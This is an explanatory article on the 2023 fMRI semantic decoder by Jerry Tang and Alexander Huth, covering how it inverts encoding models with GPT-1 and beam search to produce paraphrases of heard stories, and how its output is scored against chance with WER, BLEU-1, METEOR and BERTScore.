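# The 2023 semantic decoder of Jerry Tang and Alexander Huth: reconstructing language from fMRI

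## The recordings and the problem of slow brain signals

The semantic decoder is a computer system that turns recordings of a person's brain activity into continuous English text. Jerry Tang, then a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Texas at Austin, and Alexander Huth, an assistant professor of neuroscience and computer science there, led the work. They published it with Amanda LeBel and Shailee Jain in *Nature Neuroscience* on 1 May 2023. A participant lies in a brain scanner and listens to a story, or silently imagines telling one, and the system produces a loose paraphrase of it. When one participant heard a speaker say "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "She has not even started to learn to drive yet", according to UT Austin News' *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People’s Minds*.

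The participant needs no surgery and can hear or imagine any words, not just those on a prescribed list. Tang and Huth hope that something similar will one day help people who are conscious but cannot speak, for example after a stroke. But the scanner measures brain activity far more slowly than people talk, and much of the system is designed to cope with this.

### What the scanner measures

The scanner uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks nerve cell activity indirectly through blood oxygen. Active brain tissue draws in fresh blood, which changes the oxygen level in that spot, and the scanner picks up the change as the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. Huth called such changes "a noisy, sluggish proxy for neural activity" at a press briefing that Freeman (2023) covered in *Decoder generates language from non-invasive brain scans*.

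Each fMRI image divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and gives one number for each. In the Texas recordings, a voxel measures 2.6 mm on a side, and the scanner completes a new image every 2 seconds, an interval called the repetition time (TR). *A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models* (LeBel, Wagner and colleagues, 2023), the lab's own description of the recordings, reports more than 80,000 voxels per brain. A ten-minute story therefore yields about 300 images of more than 80,000 numbers each, which provides a great deal of spatial detail but very little detail in time.

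After a brief burst of neural activity, the BOLD signal takes about ten seconds to rise and fall. The scanner takes five images in that time, and each contains some trace of the burst. LeBel and colleagues estimate that about six words are spoken per 2-second image, and the totals for their main set of stories (78,893 words over 11,543 images) give nearly seven. Ten seconds of speech therefore contains thirty words or more, all of which can affect a single image. Press accounts put the number lower, at over 20 in Freeman's article and up to about 20 in Scientific American's *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model*, probably because a word contributes very little at the beginning and end of its ten seconds.

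The standard way to model this treats the responses to successive words as adding up. For voxel $v$ and image $t$,

$$y_v(t) = \sum_{d=1}^{4} w_{v,d} \cdot x(t-d) + \text{noise}$$

Here $y_v(t)$ is the BOLD signal of voxel $v$ in image $t$, $x(t-d)$ is a list of numbers describing the words spoken $d$ images earlier, and $w_{v,d}$ is a list of weights the model learns for that voxel and delay. With four delays, the model uses the words from 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds earlier. If $x$ describes words one at a time, swapping two neighbouring words barely changes the sum, which is one reason to expect a paraphrase from fMRI rather than a transcript.

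Scanning faster doesn't solve the problem, because it only samples the same slow signal more often. In *Cephalonauts One*, Collas, Jalouzot and colleagues (2026) recorded an image every 0.52 seconds from people listening to French podcasts, then smoothed the signal over four images at a time, which brought the effective interval back to about 2 seconds.

Still, a slow signal can carry a lot of information. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) took language models, adjusted them to predict fMRI responses, and tested them on ECoG, which records electrical activity from electrodes on the surface of the brain. The adjusted models predicted the fast recordings better, and the improvement grew with the number of fMRI stories. Some of what distinguishes one moment of speech from the next must survive the blurring. Even so, Laura Gwilliams,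 a neuroscientist at Stanford, found it "amazing" that a method with such poor resolution in time could support a language decoder at all, as she told Mesa for *What Can ChatGPT-like Language Models Tell Us About the Brain?*

### Encoding, decoding and why the team ran one backwards

An encoding model predicts the brain's response from words, while a decoding model predicts the words, or more often a numerical representation of them, from the brain's response. The survey *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (2023) describes encoding as learning a function $f_e: X \to Y$ and decoding as learning a function $f_d: Y \to X$, where $X$ is the representation of the stimulus and $Y$ is the brain activity. The same recordings can train either kind of model.

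Tang and Huth's team trained an encoding model and inverted it, rather than taking the more obvious route of learning $f_d$ directly. Their system proposes a string of words, predicts the brain activity those words would cause, and checks the prediction against the recording. This approach suits fMRI's slow signal because predicting a blurred response from words takes only a weighted sum. Recovering thirty separate words from the blurred signal is much harder, since many different strings would produce nearly the same response. Sato and Kobayashi (2025), in *Decoding Semantic Representations in the Brain Under Language Stimuli*, rebuilt the decoder on the same recordings and also credit this approach with mitigating fMRI's poor resolution in time.

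Inversion also lets a decoder identify things that were not in its training data. *BrainIAK*, a paper on a software toolkit for brain imaging, gives an example from vision. An encoding model trained on responses to lines tilted at 120° and 150° can be inverted to identify a line tilted at 142°, which the participant never saw in training. This matters even more for language, because almost every sentence in a new story is absent from the training data.

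The formal basis for the inversion is Bayes' rule, which *Spatiotemporally resolved multivariate pattern analysis for M/EEG* sets out for brain recordings in general. For a word sequence $S$ and a recorded response $R$,

$$P(S \mid R) \propto P(R \mid S)\, P(S)$$

The encoding model supplies $P(R \mid S)$, the probability of the recorded response if the person heard those words. A language model, a program that assigns probabilities to the next word, can estimate the other factor, $P(S)$, which is how likely the words are to occur as English. The recording is so blurred that countless nonsensical word sequences would fit it about as well as a proper sentence, and $P(S)$ rules them out. There are far too many possible sequences to score them all, so the decoder uses a search that keeps only a few promising candidates at a time.

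### Earlier decoders

Before 2023, decoders that worked without surgery mostly identified single words or short phrases, or picked the right sentence from a list. *Toward a universal decoder of linguistic meaning from brain activation* (Pereira, Lou and colleagues, 2018) describes one of the more ambitious decoders, which learned to map brain activity directly to meaning. The researchers represented each word as a semantic vector, a list of 300 numbers based on which words appear near it in large collections of text. They divided a vocabulary of about 30,000 words into 200 clusters of related meaning, discarded 20 that were hard to interpret, and chose one word from each of the remaining 180. Sixteen participants saw each of these words several times in the scanner, and the researchers trained a separate decoder for each person to predict a word's vector from the brain image.

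They then tested the decoders on whole sentences, and dealt with the timing problem by slowing the language down. Each sentence stayed on the screen for 4 seconds, followed by a 4-second gap, and participants saw every passage three times. The decoder had to match two sentences to their two brain images, a task where guessing gives 50%. When the sentences came from different topics, it was right 81% of the time in one experiment and 85% in another. For two sentences from the same passage, the figures dropped to 68% and 70%. In a harder test, the decoder ranked all 384 sentences of the first experiment by how well they fitted an image. It scored 0.76 on a scale where 1 means the right sentence came top and 0.5 is chance, which puts the right sentence about ninety places down the list on average.

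Pereira and colleagues could extract meaning from fMRI, including meaning absent from the training words, but their decoder did not generate text. In an open-ended version, the decoder ranked the whole 30,000-word vocabulary. For 24% of the sentences in the first experiment and 33% in the second, at least one word from the sentence ranked in the top 300, or 1%.

Surgically implanted devices, which pick up electrical activity directly, are far more accurate. In *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, Constantin (2026) reported on a patient with the paralysing disease ALS who used one independently every day for two years. However, these devices require brain surgery and typically work from the user's attempts to speak, whereas the Texas decoder works from the meaning of what a person hears or imagines.

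Huth argues that decoding meaning requires recording from much of the brain. In The Alcalde's *UT Researchers Use AI to Translate Thoughts Into Text* (2023), he said that a small patch alone offers "no good way" to get at meaning, because different kinds of ideas involve different parts of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Pereira and colleagues' 2018 data partly support him. The 5,000 voxels most useful to each of their decoders were scattered across the brain, and only 21% were in the network that specialises in language. But when the researchers used only the language network, which contains less than a tenth of the available voxels, the ranking score fell only from 0.76 to 0.70. Wide coverage helps, but "no good way" seems too strong.

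### Three people, sixteen hours each

The decoder's training data came from three people. LeBel and colleagues scanned eight volunteers, who each heard 27 stories, and three of them returned for ten more sessions. Those three heard 82 stories in total, lasting 949 minutes (just under 16 hours) over 15 sessions. According to a photo caption in NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023), the participants were members of the lab.

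The stories came from *The Moth*, a podcast on which people tell true, unscripted stories about their own lives, and from *Modern Love*, a *New York Times* podcast. Each story has a single speaker. Huth told BBC Science Focus (*This machine can read your mind*) that the team mostly looked for stories the participants would enjoy, because bored listeners give poor fMRI data. The participants lay in a 3-tesla Siemens scanner, wearing in-ear headphones, with their heads in foam cases that the researchers had milled to fit each person. Their only task was to listen. Afterwards the researchers transcribed every story by hand and checked the timing of each word against the audio.

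They kept one ten-minute story, Jennifer Hixson's "Where There's Smoke", out of the training data to use as a test. Each participant heard it five times, in separate sessions. Averaging the five recordings, as Sato and Kobayashi did in their re-run, reduces the noise, by a factor of about 2.2 (the square root of five) if the noise is independent from one session to the next. Averaging is a sensible way to measure how good a model is, but it makes the test easier than real use would be, because people would not want to repeat a thought on five separate days to communicate it.

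The three participants were also unusually good subjects. LeBel and colleagues report that, of the eight volunteers, these three moved least and gave the most consistent responses when they heard the same story again. Their results show what fMRI decoding can do under favourable conditions, and it would probably work less well on an average member of the public.

### Why so many hours from so few people

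The team fits a separate encoding model for each voxel in each person, and each model has many weights to estimate. In Sato and Kobayashi's version of the decoder, the language model describes each word with 768 numbers, and four delays make that 3,072 weights per voxel. Sixteen hours of scanning gives about 28,000 images, or nine per weight, but the images are noisy and each closely resembles the one before. With the five or so hours of training stories that the other five volunteers heard, there would be about three images per weight.

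Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023), in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, trained encoding models on different amounts of data from three people, up to 20 hours each. Every tenfold increase in the number of stories improved the predictions of brain activity by 122%, while a tenfold increase in the size of the language model improved them by only about 4.4%. LeBel and colleagues, however, write that their participants "appear to reach a plateau" as the number of stories grows. The two findings are compatible if performance grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, because each extra story then adds less than the one before, which looks like levelling off on an ordinary graph.

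All of this concerns encoding, but Jalouzot, Thual and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants*, used the Texas recordings to study whether decoding works better with a few people scanned for a long time or more people scanned for less. Their decoder converts brain images directly into a numerical representation of the text, then tries to identify the passage the person was hearing from about 2,000 candidates. It succeeds if the right passage is among its top ten guesses, which would happen by chance one time in 200. (The paper gives chance as 0.05%, but that is the rate for a single guess.) The success rate averaged 27% for the three people with 13.5 hours of training data each and 6% for the five with about 4 hours each.

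That comparison overstates the effect of the extra hours, because the three people with the most data also kept stillest and responded most consistently. Better evidence comes from Jalouzot and colleagues, who trained on larger and larger portions of one person's recordings at a time. Accuracy kept rising and had not leveled off at 13.5 hours.

Jalouzot and colleagues also trained shared decoders on all 255 possible combinations of the eight participants, with a separate first layer for each person to allow for differences between brains. The shared decoders did no better than individual ones, and for some participants the ones trained on larger groups did worse. It made almost no difference whether the participants had heard the same stories or different ones. The researchers conclude that it is better to use scanner time to record more hours per person, at least with a group this small,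 but they leave open whether hundreds of participants would change the result. Their decoder also only picks out passages rather than generating text. Tang and Huth, whose decoder does generate text, have since had some success in using other people's recordings to reduce the hours a new participant needs.

*Cephalonauts One* takes the same approach further. Collas and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the 2025 study, scanned three French speakers for 30 hours each, nearly twice as long as the Texas participants. (Most large collections of this kind scan more people for less time. One called Narratives covers 345 people, with at most about 2 hours from each.) On a similar test, again with about 2,000 candidates, the success rate rose from between 4% and 6% with the least training data to between 22% and 27% with the most, and it was still rising. These results suggest that the Texas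 decoder, which worked with 16 hours of data per participant, would have been better with more.

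## How the decoder turns brain activity into text

For a recorded response $R$, the decoder looks for the word sequence $S$ that gives the largest product of the two factors in Bayes' rule:

$$\hat{S} = \arg\max_S \; P(R \mid S)\,P(S)$$

The decoder builds its text one word at a time because there are too many possible word sequences to test them all. Even the 4,668-word vocabulary that Suvakovic, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) used to rebuild the decoder in *The Capacity of Thought* allows about $5 \times 10^{36}$ sequences of ten words. GPT-1, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2018, generates possible next words, and a word-rate model estimates when words occurred. A noise model turns the mismatch between the encoding model's prediction and the recording into a probability.

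### From words to a predicted response

The lab gets the 768 numbers that describe a word by feeding GPT-1 the word and the five words before it, then reading the values at the ninth of the model's twelve layers. The earlier words matter because context changes how the brain responds. Ye, Ai and colleagues (2023), in *Language Generation from Brain Recordings*, give the example of "flat", which evokes different responses in "flat object" and "flat emotion". Sato and Kobayashi compared the layers of GPT-1 and found that layer 9 predicted brain activity best. Antonello and colleagues, in their 2023 scaling study, also found that OPT models predict best about three quarters of the way through their layers.

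LeBel and colleagues describe how the lab matches the words to the rate of the brain images. For each feature, their code places a spike at the midpoint of every word, scaled by the feature's value, with zeros everywhere else. A Lanczos filter then smooths out changes faster than one cycle every four seconds, the fastest that images taken every two seconds can capture. The code then samples the smoothed curve at the time of each image.

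The regression then fits separate weights to a copy of these features for each of the four delays. As the tutorial *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* explains, this lets the model learn the timing of each voxel's response instead of assuming that all voxels respond at the same speed.

Many of these inputs are nearly redundant, since the features at one delay closely resemble those at the next. Ordinary regression could give one copy a huge positive weight and its neighbour a huge negative one, which might fit the training stories well and new stories badly. Ridge regression discourages this by choosing the weights that minimise

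$$\sum_t \bigl(y_v(t) - \hat{y}_v(t)\bigr)^2 + \alpha \sum_j w_{v,j}^2$$

The first sum is the squared prediction error for voxel $v$, and the second grows with the size of the weights. A larger $\alpha$ pushes the weights closer to zero. Sato and Kobayashi tried ten values between 10 and 1,000 for each voxel, and kept whichever best predicted parts of the training data that they had set aside. (Suvakovic and colleagues say that ridge regression is necessary because neighbouring voxels are correlated. But each voxel has its own regression, so the correlations that cause trouble are those among the word features.)

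The Texas decoder models the brain's response as a weighted sum, which is a crude model. In *MapGuide*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2024) tried a nonlinear encoding model in its place, and the decoded text got worse for all three participants. Their own system predicts a representation of the text from brain activity, and a nonlinear model worked better for that task.

The decoder uses only the 10,000 voxels whose responses the encoding model predicts best, out of more than 80,000. When Suvakovic and colleagues raised the number to 15,000 for one participant, the average scores improved only slightly.

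### From a mismatch to a probability

Even the correct words will not predict the recording exactly, so the decoder needs to know how large an error to expect. Antonello, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Bytes Can You Take Out Of Brain-To-Text Decoding?*, a later paper from the Texas lab, describe the noise model as a multivariate Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. Its mean is the predicted response $\hat{R}(S)$, which gives

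$$\log P(R \mid S) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(R - \hat{R}(S)\bigr)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \bigl(R - \hat{R}(S)\bigr) + \text{constant}$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how large each voxel's errors tend to be and how the errors of different voxels vary together. The lab estimates it from the encoding model's errors on stories held out of training, because errors on the training stories would be misleadingly small.

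In a single step with invented numbers, two voxels respond with values of 1.0 and 0.2, and the decoder has to choose between "drive" and "swim". The noise is independent in the two voxels, with a variance of 0.25 in each.

| Candidate | Predicted response | Recorded minus predicted | Log-likelihood, without the shared constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| drive | (0.9, 0.3) | (0.1, −0.1) | −0.04 |
| swim | (0.1, 0.8) | (0.9, −0.6) | −2.34 |

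For "drive", the squared errors add up to 0.02, and dividing by twice the variance gives 0.04. The two log-likelihoods differ by 2.30, and $e^{2.30}$ is about 10, so the recording is about ten times as likely under "drive" as under "swim".

In real recordings, errors in different voxels are correlated, because a small head movement or a change in breathing can shift many voxels at once. Suppose the errors in the two invented voxels have a correlation of 0.8, and compare two more candidates whose predictions are off by 0.5 in each voxel. The first is too low in both voxels, and the second is too low in one and too high in the other. With independent noise, both would score −1.0. With correlated noise, the first scores −0.56 and the second −5.0, which means the recorded activity is about 85 times more likely under the first candidate. An error in the same direction in both voxels is probably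 shared noise, so it is weaker evidence that the words are wrong than errors in opposite directions are.

If the decoder ignored these correlations, it would treat one shared disturbance as thousands of separate pieces of evidence, and might choose words that happened to match the disturbance. But the correlations are hard to estimate, because ten thousand voxels form about 50 million pairs and the lab has fewer than 30,000 training images per person. $\Sigma$ can therefore only be approximate.

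### When the words come, and what they might be

The decoder also needs to estimate how many words to produce. The word-rate model, a linear regression, estimates this number for each TR from activity in the auditory cortex, the part of the brain that processes sound. It uses the images taken one to four TRs after the words. The encoding model works in the opposite direction, predicting brain activity from words.

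To find each participant's auditory cortex, LeBel and colleagues played a one-minute clip ten times. It contained 20 seconds each of music by Arcade Fire, speech by the radio presenter Ira Glass and the sound of a babbling brook. The researchers selected the voxels that responded consistently across the ten repeats.

Sato and Kobayashi built a version that counts tokens, the words and word fragments that language models work with. Its estimates correlated at 0.74 with the true counts on the test story. They then spread the estimated number evenly over the interval, so three words in 2 seconds would be about two thirds of a second apart. People do not speak that evenly, but small timing errors matter little because the fMRI signal is so slow. A wrong count matters more because it gives the decoder too many or too few words to fill in.

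GPT-1 supplies the candidates for each word and also provides the features for the encoding model. Tang's team had fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further, on Reddit comments and 240 stories from *The Moth* and *Modern Love*. The stories total over 400,000 words, and participants heard none of them in the scanner. The fine-tuned model tends to produce text that reads like a personal story, which suits the test material and helps its scores.

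Always choosing the most likely continuation tends to produce incoherent or repetitive text, according to *Decoding Continuous Character-based Language from Non-invasive Brain Recordings* (2024), which describes a Chinese decoder built on the same plan. Both decoders instead use nucleus sampling, which draws candidates from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. Sato and Kobayashi set the total at 90% and also excluded any word less than a tenth as likely as the most likely word. For example, if GPT-1 gave the most likely word a probability of 30%, no word below 3% could become a candidate.

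The Chinese decoder also filters out any character that appears fewer than twice in the encoding model's training data. This is sensible, because the model can't predict much about the brain's response to a character it was hardly trained on, but it means that rare characters can never appear in the output.

### Beam search

Beam search keeps several partial texts at once. This reduces the risk of getting stuck with a mistake, which a decoder that kept only the best word at each step could not undo. Sato and Kobayashi kept five partial texts and had the decoded text begin with "He", "I", "It", "She" or "They".

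Whenever the word-rate model indicates a new word, GPT-1 generates possible continuations for each text on the beam. The encoding model predicts the brain's response to every extended text, and the noise model scores each prediction against the recording. The decoder keeps the five best extended texts overall and repeats the process for each new word until the end of the scan.

Suppose one of the texts in the invented example is "she has not learned to". GPT-1 generates both "drive" and "swim" as continuations, and "drive" scores ten times better. But "swim" stays on the beam if it is among the best five, and it may overtake "drive" if it fits the next few images better. A wider beam allows more such reversals but requires more computation. *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry* (2026) describes a later decoder that keeps 12 texts and considers 96 continuations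 of each, or 1,152 candidates at every step.

If GPT-1 never suggests the right word, the decoder can't choose it, however well it would have matched the recording, and a better encoding model wouldn't fix this. Ye and colleagues tried to measure how often this might happen by scrambling the brain data in their own system. The correct next token was missing from the system's five most likely suggestions 39% of the time. That figure doesn't carry over to the Texas decoder, because Ye's system uses Llama-2 rather than GPT-1, and the Texas decoder's nucleus sampling has no fixed limit of five. It does show that even a much larger language model often fails to rank the right word near the top. Unexpected words, which often carry the most information, are the most likely to be lost this way.

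Early mistakes also affect later words. Once "swim" is in every text on the beam, GPT-1 is more likely to suggest "in the pool" than "on the motorway". The mistake also distorts the scoring, because the encoding model uses the previous five words along with each new one. Even when the new word is right, the model predicts the response to it in the wrong context. Ye and colleagues warn that such errors can accumulate when a decoder uses its own output as the prompt for the next step. The damage is probably limited, though, because a wrong word drops out of the encoding model's context after five more words and the recording keeps supplying new evidence. Antonello and colleagues say in their 2024 paper that the search does get stuck in bad stretches of text, but these tend to be temporary.

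### Does the language model help choose the winner?

The formula at the start of this section multiplies $P(R \mid S)$ by $P(S)$, which suggests that a candidate's score should depend on how likely it is as English as well as how well it matches the recording. Accounts of the decoder differ on whether its scores include $P(S)$. Suvakovic and colleagues write in one place that the encoding model reranks the language model's suggestions, and in another that the decoder scores candidates against both the noise model and "the language prior", meaning $P(S)$.

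The lab's description points to the simpler arrangement, in which GPT-1 only generates candidates. Antonello and colleagues write that the language model proposes continuations by sampling from $P(S)$, the encoding model evaluates $P(R \mid S)$ for each, and the most likely ones stay on the beam. Later they describe the standard search as trying to maximise $P(R \mid S)$, without mentioning $P(S)$. Tang, LeBel and colleagues give a similar account in *Semantic decoding of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, a conference abstract from the year before the main paper. They say that the decoder identifies the most likely text by comparing predicted responses with recorded ones. Sato and Kobayashi also score candidates with the Gaussian alone.

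So $P(S)$ determines which words the decoder considers, and the brain data determines which of them it chooses. If GPT-1 rated "swim" five times as likely as "drive", the full formula would reduce the ten-to-one lead of "drive" to two to one. In the actual search, the lead stays at ten to one as long as GPT-1 suggests both words. The decoder therefore only approximates the Bayesian formula.

A strong language model can easily drown out a weak brain signal. Suvakovic and colleagues built a system that feeds brain activity directly into a language model, Llama 3.2. It picked the correct next word out of 100 options 43% of the time, but it did equally well when they replaced the brain data with zeros.

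But the decoder might work better if the language model also influenced the final choice. *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG* (2026) tested this with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. That system uses the brain data to shortlist words, and an adjustable weight sets how much their ranking depends on the brain data and how much on the language model GPT-2. With beam search, an intermediate weight gave the best results for both heard and imagined speech. MEG measures a very different signal from fMRI, so the best weight on the language model in the Texas decoder could be quite different, even close to zero. Still, Antonello and colleagues suspect that their search handles $P(S)$ poorly, and suggest that fixing this could help more than better estimates of the brain's response.

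### Larger models and combined decodings

In the 2024 paper, the researchers made two changes to the decoder. They replaced GPT-1 as the source of the encoding model's features with Llama-2, which has 13 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many. They also gave Llama-2 much more than five words of context. They largely followed the method of the 2023 scaling study by Antonello and colleagues, in which the context grows to 512 tokens before the program cuts it back to 256. GPT-1 still suggested the words, which kept the comparison fair, since a new source of suggestions could have changed the scores regardless of how well the encoding model worked.

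The other change, which accounted for most of the improvement, was to decode the same recording many times and combine the results. The researchers trained up to 50 encoding models for each person, leaving a different story out of the training data each time, and used each model to produce a separate text. Small differences in training are enough to change the text the search produces, so inaccurate passages tend to occur in different places, while themes present in the brain data should recur across the texts.

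To combine the texts, the researchers used minimum Bayes risk decoding, which chooses the output with the smallest expected error when the right answer is uncertain. Here the decodings $S_1, \dots, S_N$ stand in for the possible right answers, and the method looks for the text $T$ closest in meaning to all of them:

$$\hat{T} = \arg\max_T \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{BERTScore}(S_i, T)$$

BERTScore measures how similar two texts are in meaning. The decoder finds the text $T$ with another beam search. This search scores candidates by their similarity to the existing decodings rather than their fit to the recording. It compares only the latest 20 words at a time, so that $T$ stays in time with the story.

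As another invented example, suppose the three decodings are "she can't drive yet", "she never learned to drive" and "she was swimming again". A sentence about not being able to drive will be close to the first two, so it will be chosen over one about swimming. The chosen text does not have to match any of the three decodings word for word.

This works only for mistakes that the decodings don't share. All 50 models are trained on nearly the same stories, use the same noisy recording and select from GPT-1's suggestions, so an error from any of these sources can appear in every decoding. The method is also very slow. Decoding a 15-minute scan with the best version took Antonello and colleagues about 500 hours on an A100, a high-end graphics processor, or roughly 2,000 times the length of the scan.

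## How close the text comes to the original

### What the decoder keeps and loses

In the driver's license example, the decoder kept the idea of someone who can't yet drive. It dropped the license, changed "I" to "she", and made the claim stronger, since a person without a license may still have had lessons. UT Austin News gives a second example, in which the participant heard "I didn't know whether to scream, cry or run away" and then "Leave me alone!" The decoder produced "Started to scream and cry, and then she just said", followed by "I told you to leave me alone". This keeps the screaming, the crying and the demand to be left alone, but it omits running away and turns things the speaker only considered doing into things she did.

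The university's image of decoder output shows segments that were "manually selected and annotated to demonstrate typical decoder behaviors", according to its caption. In its announcement, the university also estimates that the text closely matches the intended meaning about half the time, but doesn't explain who judged this or how.

Longer stretches of output look less impressive. Sato and Kobayashi re-ran the decoder with the original fine-tuned GPT-1 and printed the text for all three participants. In one passage, a woman uses the only match in a pack to light cigarettes for herself and the narrator:

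| | Text |
|---|---|
| Story | "she strikes again yes fire puff inhale mm sweet kiss of that cigarette" |
| Participant 1 | "it is delicious it tastes like heaven i feel so relaxed and happy" |
| Participant 2 | "it blew up with a little pop and a puff of smoke" |
| Participant 3 | "the ball explodes with a loud explosion of blood" |

The first text describes the pleasure as coming from food, the second includes the flame and the smoke, and the third describes little more than something going off. A reader would not guess from these three texts alone that two people were smoking.

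The decoder also mixes people up. "It doesn't know who is doing what to whom," Huth told reporters, according to Science News' *Neuroscientists decoded people's thoughts using brain scans*, which adds that the researchers don't know why it struggles with pronouns. Changing "I" to "she" might be right in a sense, because a listener may well think of the storyteller as "she". But the decoder also makes the opposite mistake. In Sato and Kobayashi's test story, a man asks a woman whether she is all right. The decoder produced "the guy said to me are you okay", which keeps the question but puts the narrator in the woman's place.

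One possible explanation comes from *When word order matters*, an fMRI study by Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025, revised May 2026). They scanned 30 people reading 108 sentences, many of which used nearly the same words in different roles, such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and versions with the people and things swapped. They then checked whether sentences that produced similar brain responses also had similar representations in various language models. For pairs that shared most of their words, the correlation was −0.05 for transformers, the family of models that includes GPT-1, and 0.07 for a model that labels each word's role. Both correlations are small, but they differed clearly because the transformers represented sentences with swapped roles as too similar.

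If GPT-1's features have the same weakness, the encoding model would predict almost the same response no matter who brought the equipment to whom, and the decoder would have little basis for choosing between the two versions. Fodor and colleagues did not test this on the Texas decoder, and their participants read separate sentences rather than listening to stories. The slow BOLD signal, which carries very little information about the order of neighbouring words, could cause the same confusion by itself.

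### Scoring a paraphrase

The strictest of the usual measures is the word error rate (WER), which counts the changes needed to turn the decoded text into the original:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{\text{substitutions} + \text{deletions} + \text{insertions}}{\text{number of words in the original}}$$

The decoded driver's license sentence shares only the word "yet" with the original. Recovering the seven-word original takes nine changes, so the WER is 129%, worse than the 100% a blank page would score. Science News gives the decoder's overall WER as 92% to 94%, and quotes Huth's objection that this "doesn't account for how it paraphrases things".

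BLEU-1 is the share of decoded words that also occur in the original, with a penalty if the decoded text is too short. The driver's license sentence scores 0.1 because one of its ten decoded words matches. METEOR also counts synonyms and different forms of the same word as matches, gives more weight to how much of the original the decoded text covers, and lowers the score if the matching words are in a different order.

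BERTScore tries to measure meaning. A language model turns every word in both texts into a vector that depends on its context, and each word of the original is then paired with the most similar word in the decoded text. The version that Sato and Kobayashi took over from the 2023 study is

$$\text{BERTScore} = \frac{\sum_i w_i \max_j \cos(x_i, y_j)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $x_i$ and $y_j$ are the vectors for words in the original and the decoded text, $\cos$ measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and $w_i$ gives rarer words more weight.

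Researchers calculate these scores over a 20-second window, slide the window along the story, and average the results. Twenty seconds of speech contains sixty words or more. For BLEU-1 and BERTScore, a word can be matched with one anywhere in the window, so being a few seconds early or late lowers the decoder's scores only slightly.

A score also needs a chance level, because any two English stories share words such as "and", "I" and "was". To find it, researchers have the language model write text without any brain data and score that against the original in the same way. Zhao and colleagues used 200 such texts, and Sato and Kobayashi used 300. Ye, Ai and colleagues (2023), in *BrainLLM*, list the 2023 decoder's scores on "Where There's Smoke" next to its chance level:

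| | BLEU-1 | METEOR | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| No brain data | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.964 |
| Participant 1 | 0.233 | 0.162 | 0.941 |
| Participant 2 | 0.243 | 0.168 | 0.935 |
| Participant 3 | 0.247 | 0.170 | 0.924 |

Suvakovic and colleagues report the same ranges for BLEU-1 and METEOR, and a BERTScore of about 0.81. They give the WER as about −0.92. They explain that they present WER as a score where higher is better and a negative number means an error rate above 100%. By that definition, −0.92 would be an error rate of 192%, which contradicts the other sources. Most likely, they put a minus sign in front of the ordinary error rate of 0.92.

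The brain data therefore lowers the WER by only two to four percentage points, and a program with no access to the brain can reach about four fifths of the decoder's BLEU-1 score. The improvement is consistent, however. When Zhao and colleagues re-ran the decoder, between 81% and 87% of windows, depending on the participant, scored higher than the random texts on BERTScore. This doesn't conflict with the university's "about half", because scoring higher than random text is much easier than closely matching the intended meaning.

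A BERTScore of 0.81 means very little without a baseline. Suvakovic and colleagues also built their own decoder, whose text for a whole story shared almost no words with the original (a BLEU-1 of 0.003) but still had a BERTScore of 0.77. The scale also depends on which model supplies the vectors. Sato and Kobayashi used a different one, and their windows scored roughly between 0.3 and 0.6. Antonello and colleagues, from the Texas lab, call the raw values "somewhat arbitrary" and instead report how far they are above chance.

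Some researchers still take raw BERTScores at face value. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) reports scores of 0.81 to 0.83 for text decoded from fMRI and concludes that the text "reliably preserves the semantic content" of the original. The best of those decoders had a word error rate of 4.22, or more than four errors for every word of the original. Its text may well have captured some of the meaning, but a BERTScore in that range can't show that it did.

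### How much comes from the language model

Sato and Kobayashi tried four language models in the decoder: the original fine-tuned GPT-1, GPT-1 without the extra training, and two much larger models, Llama 3 and OPT. Each model supplied both the features for the encoding model and the suggested words. With every model and every participant, the decoded text for the whole story scored significantly higher than text the same model wrote without brain data, so the brain recordings clearly contribute something.

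The choice of language model made a large difference, however. On BERTScore, the fine-tuned GPT-1 scored above chance in 94% of the windows, compared with 28% to 44% for the other three models. Even the text it generated without brain data scored higher than the text the others generated with brain data. Sato and Kobayashi attribute this to its extra training on similar stories and its smaller vocabulary, which leads it to use the storytellers' words more often.

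That head start can't fully explain the 94%, because each decoder had to beat text that its own model generated without brain data. Perhaps the brain data is more useful when the model suggests the kinds of words that storytellers use, since the decoder can use the data only to choose among the model's suggestions. Encoding models built with Llama 3 and OPT predicted brain activity more accurately than those built with the untuned GPT-1, but the decoded text was slightly worse.

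The gap narrowed when Sato and Kobayashi used a measure that compares the overall meaning of two passages instead of matching individual words. On this measure, all four decoders beat chance in 58% to 82% of windows, and all of them scored higher than text the fine-tuned model generated without brain data. So part of the fine-tuned model's advantage on BERTScore probably came from vocabulary and style. This also suggests that the published scores would fall if people listened to something less like a personal story, such as a lecture.

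Suvakovic and colleagues rebuilt the Texas decoder for the third participant, who had the best scores in 2023, and tested it on three other personal stories that they had held out of training. BLEU-1 averaged 0.181 and METEOR 0.134, compared with 0.247 and 0.170 for the same person on "Where There's Smoke". The average BERTScore was 0.808, almost the same as the original 0.81, which is another sign that the raw score varies little. When they used more voxels and generated candidate words with GPT-2, BLEU-1 rose to 0.195 and METEOR to 0.144.

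The method ran successfully on new material, but fewer words matched. It is hard to tell how much worse it really did, because the chance level differs from story to story and Suvakovic and colleagues give no scores for text generated without brain data for these three. Their BLEU-1 of 0.181 is below the chance level for "Where There's Smoke", but the chance level for the new stories might be lower.

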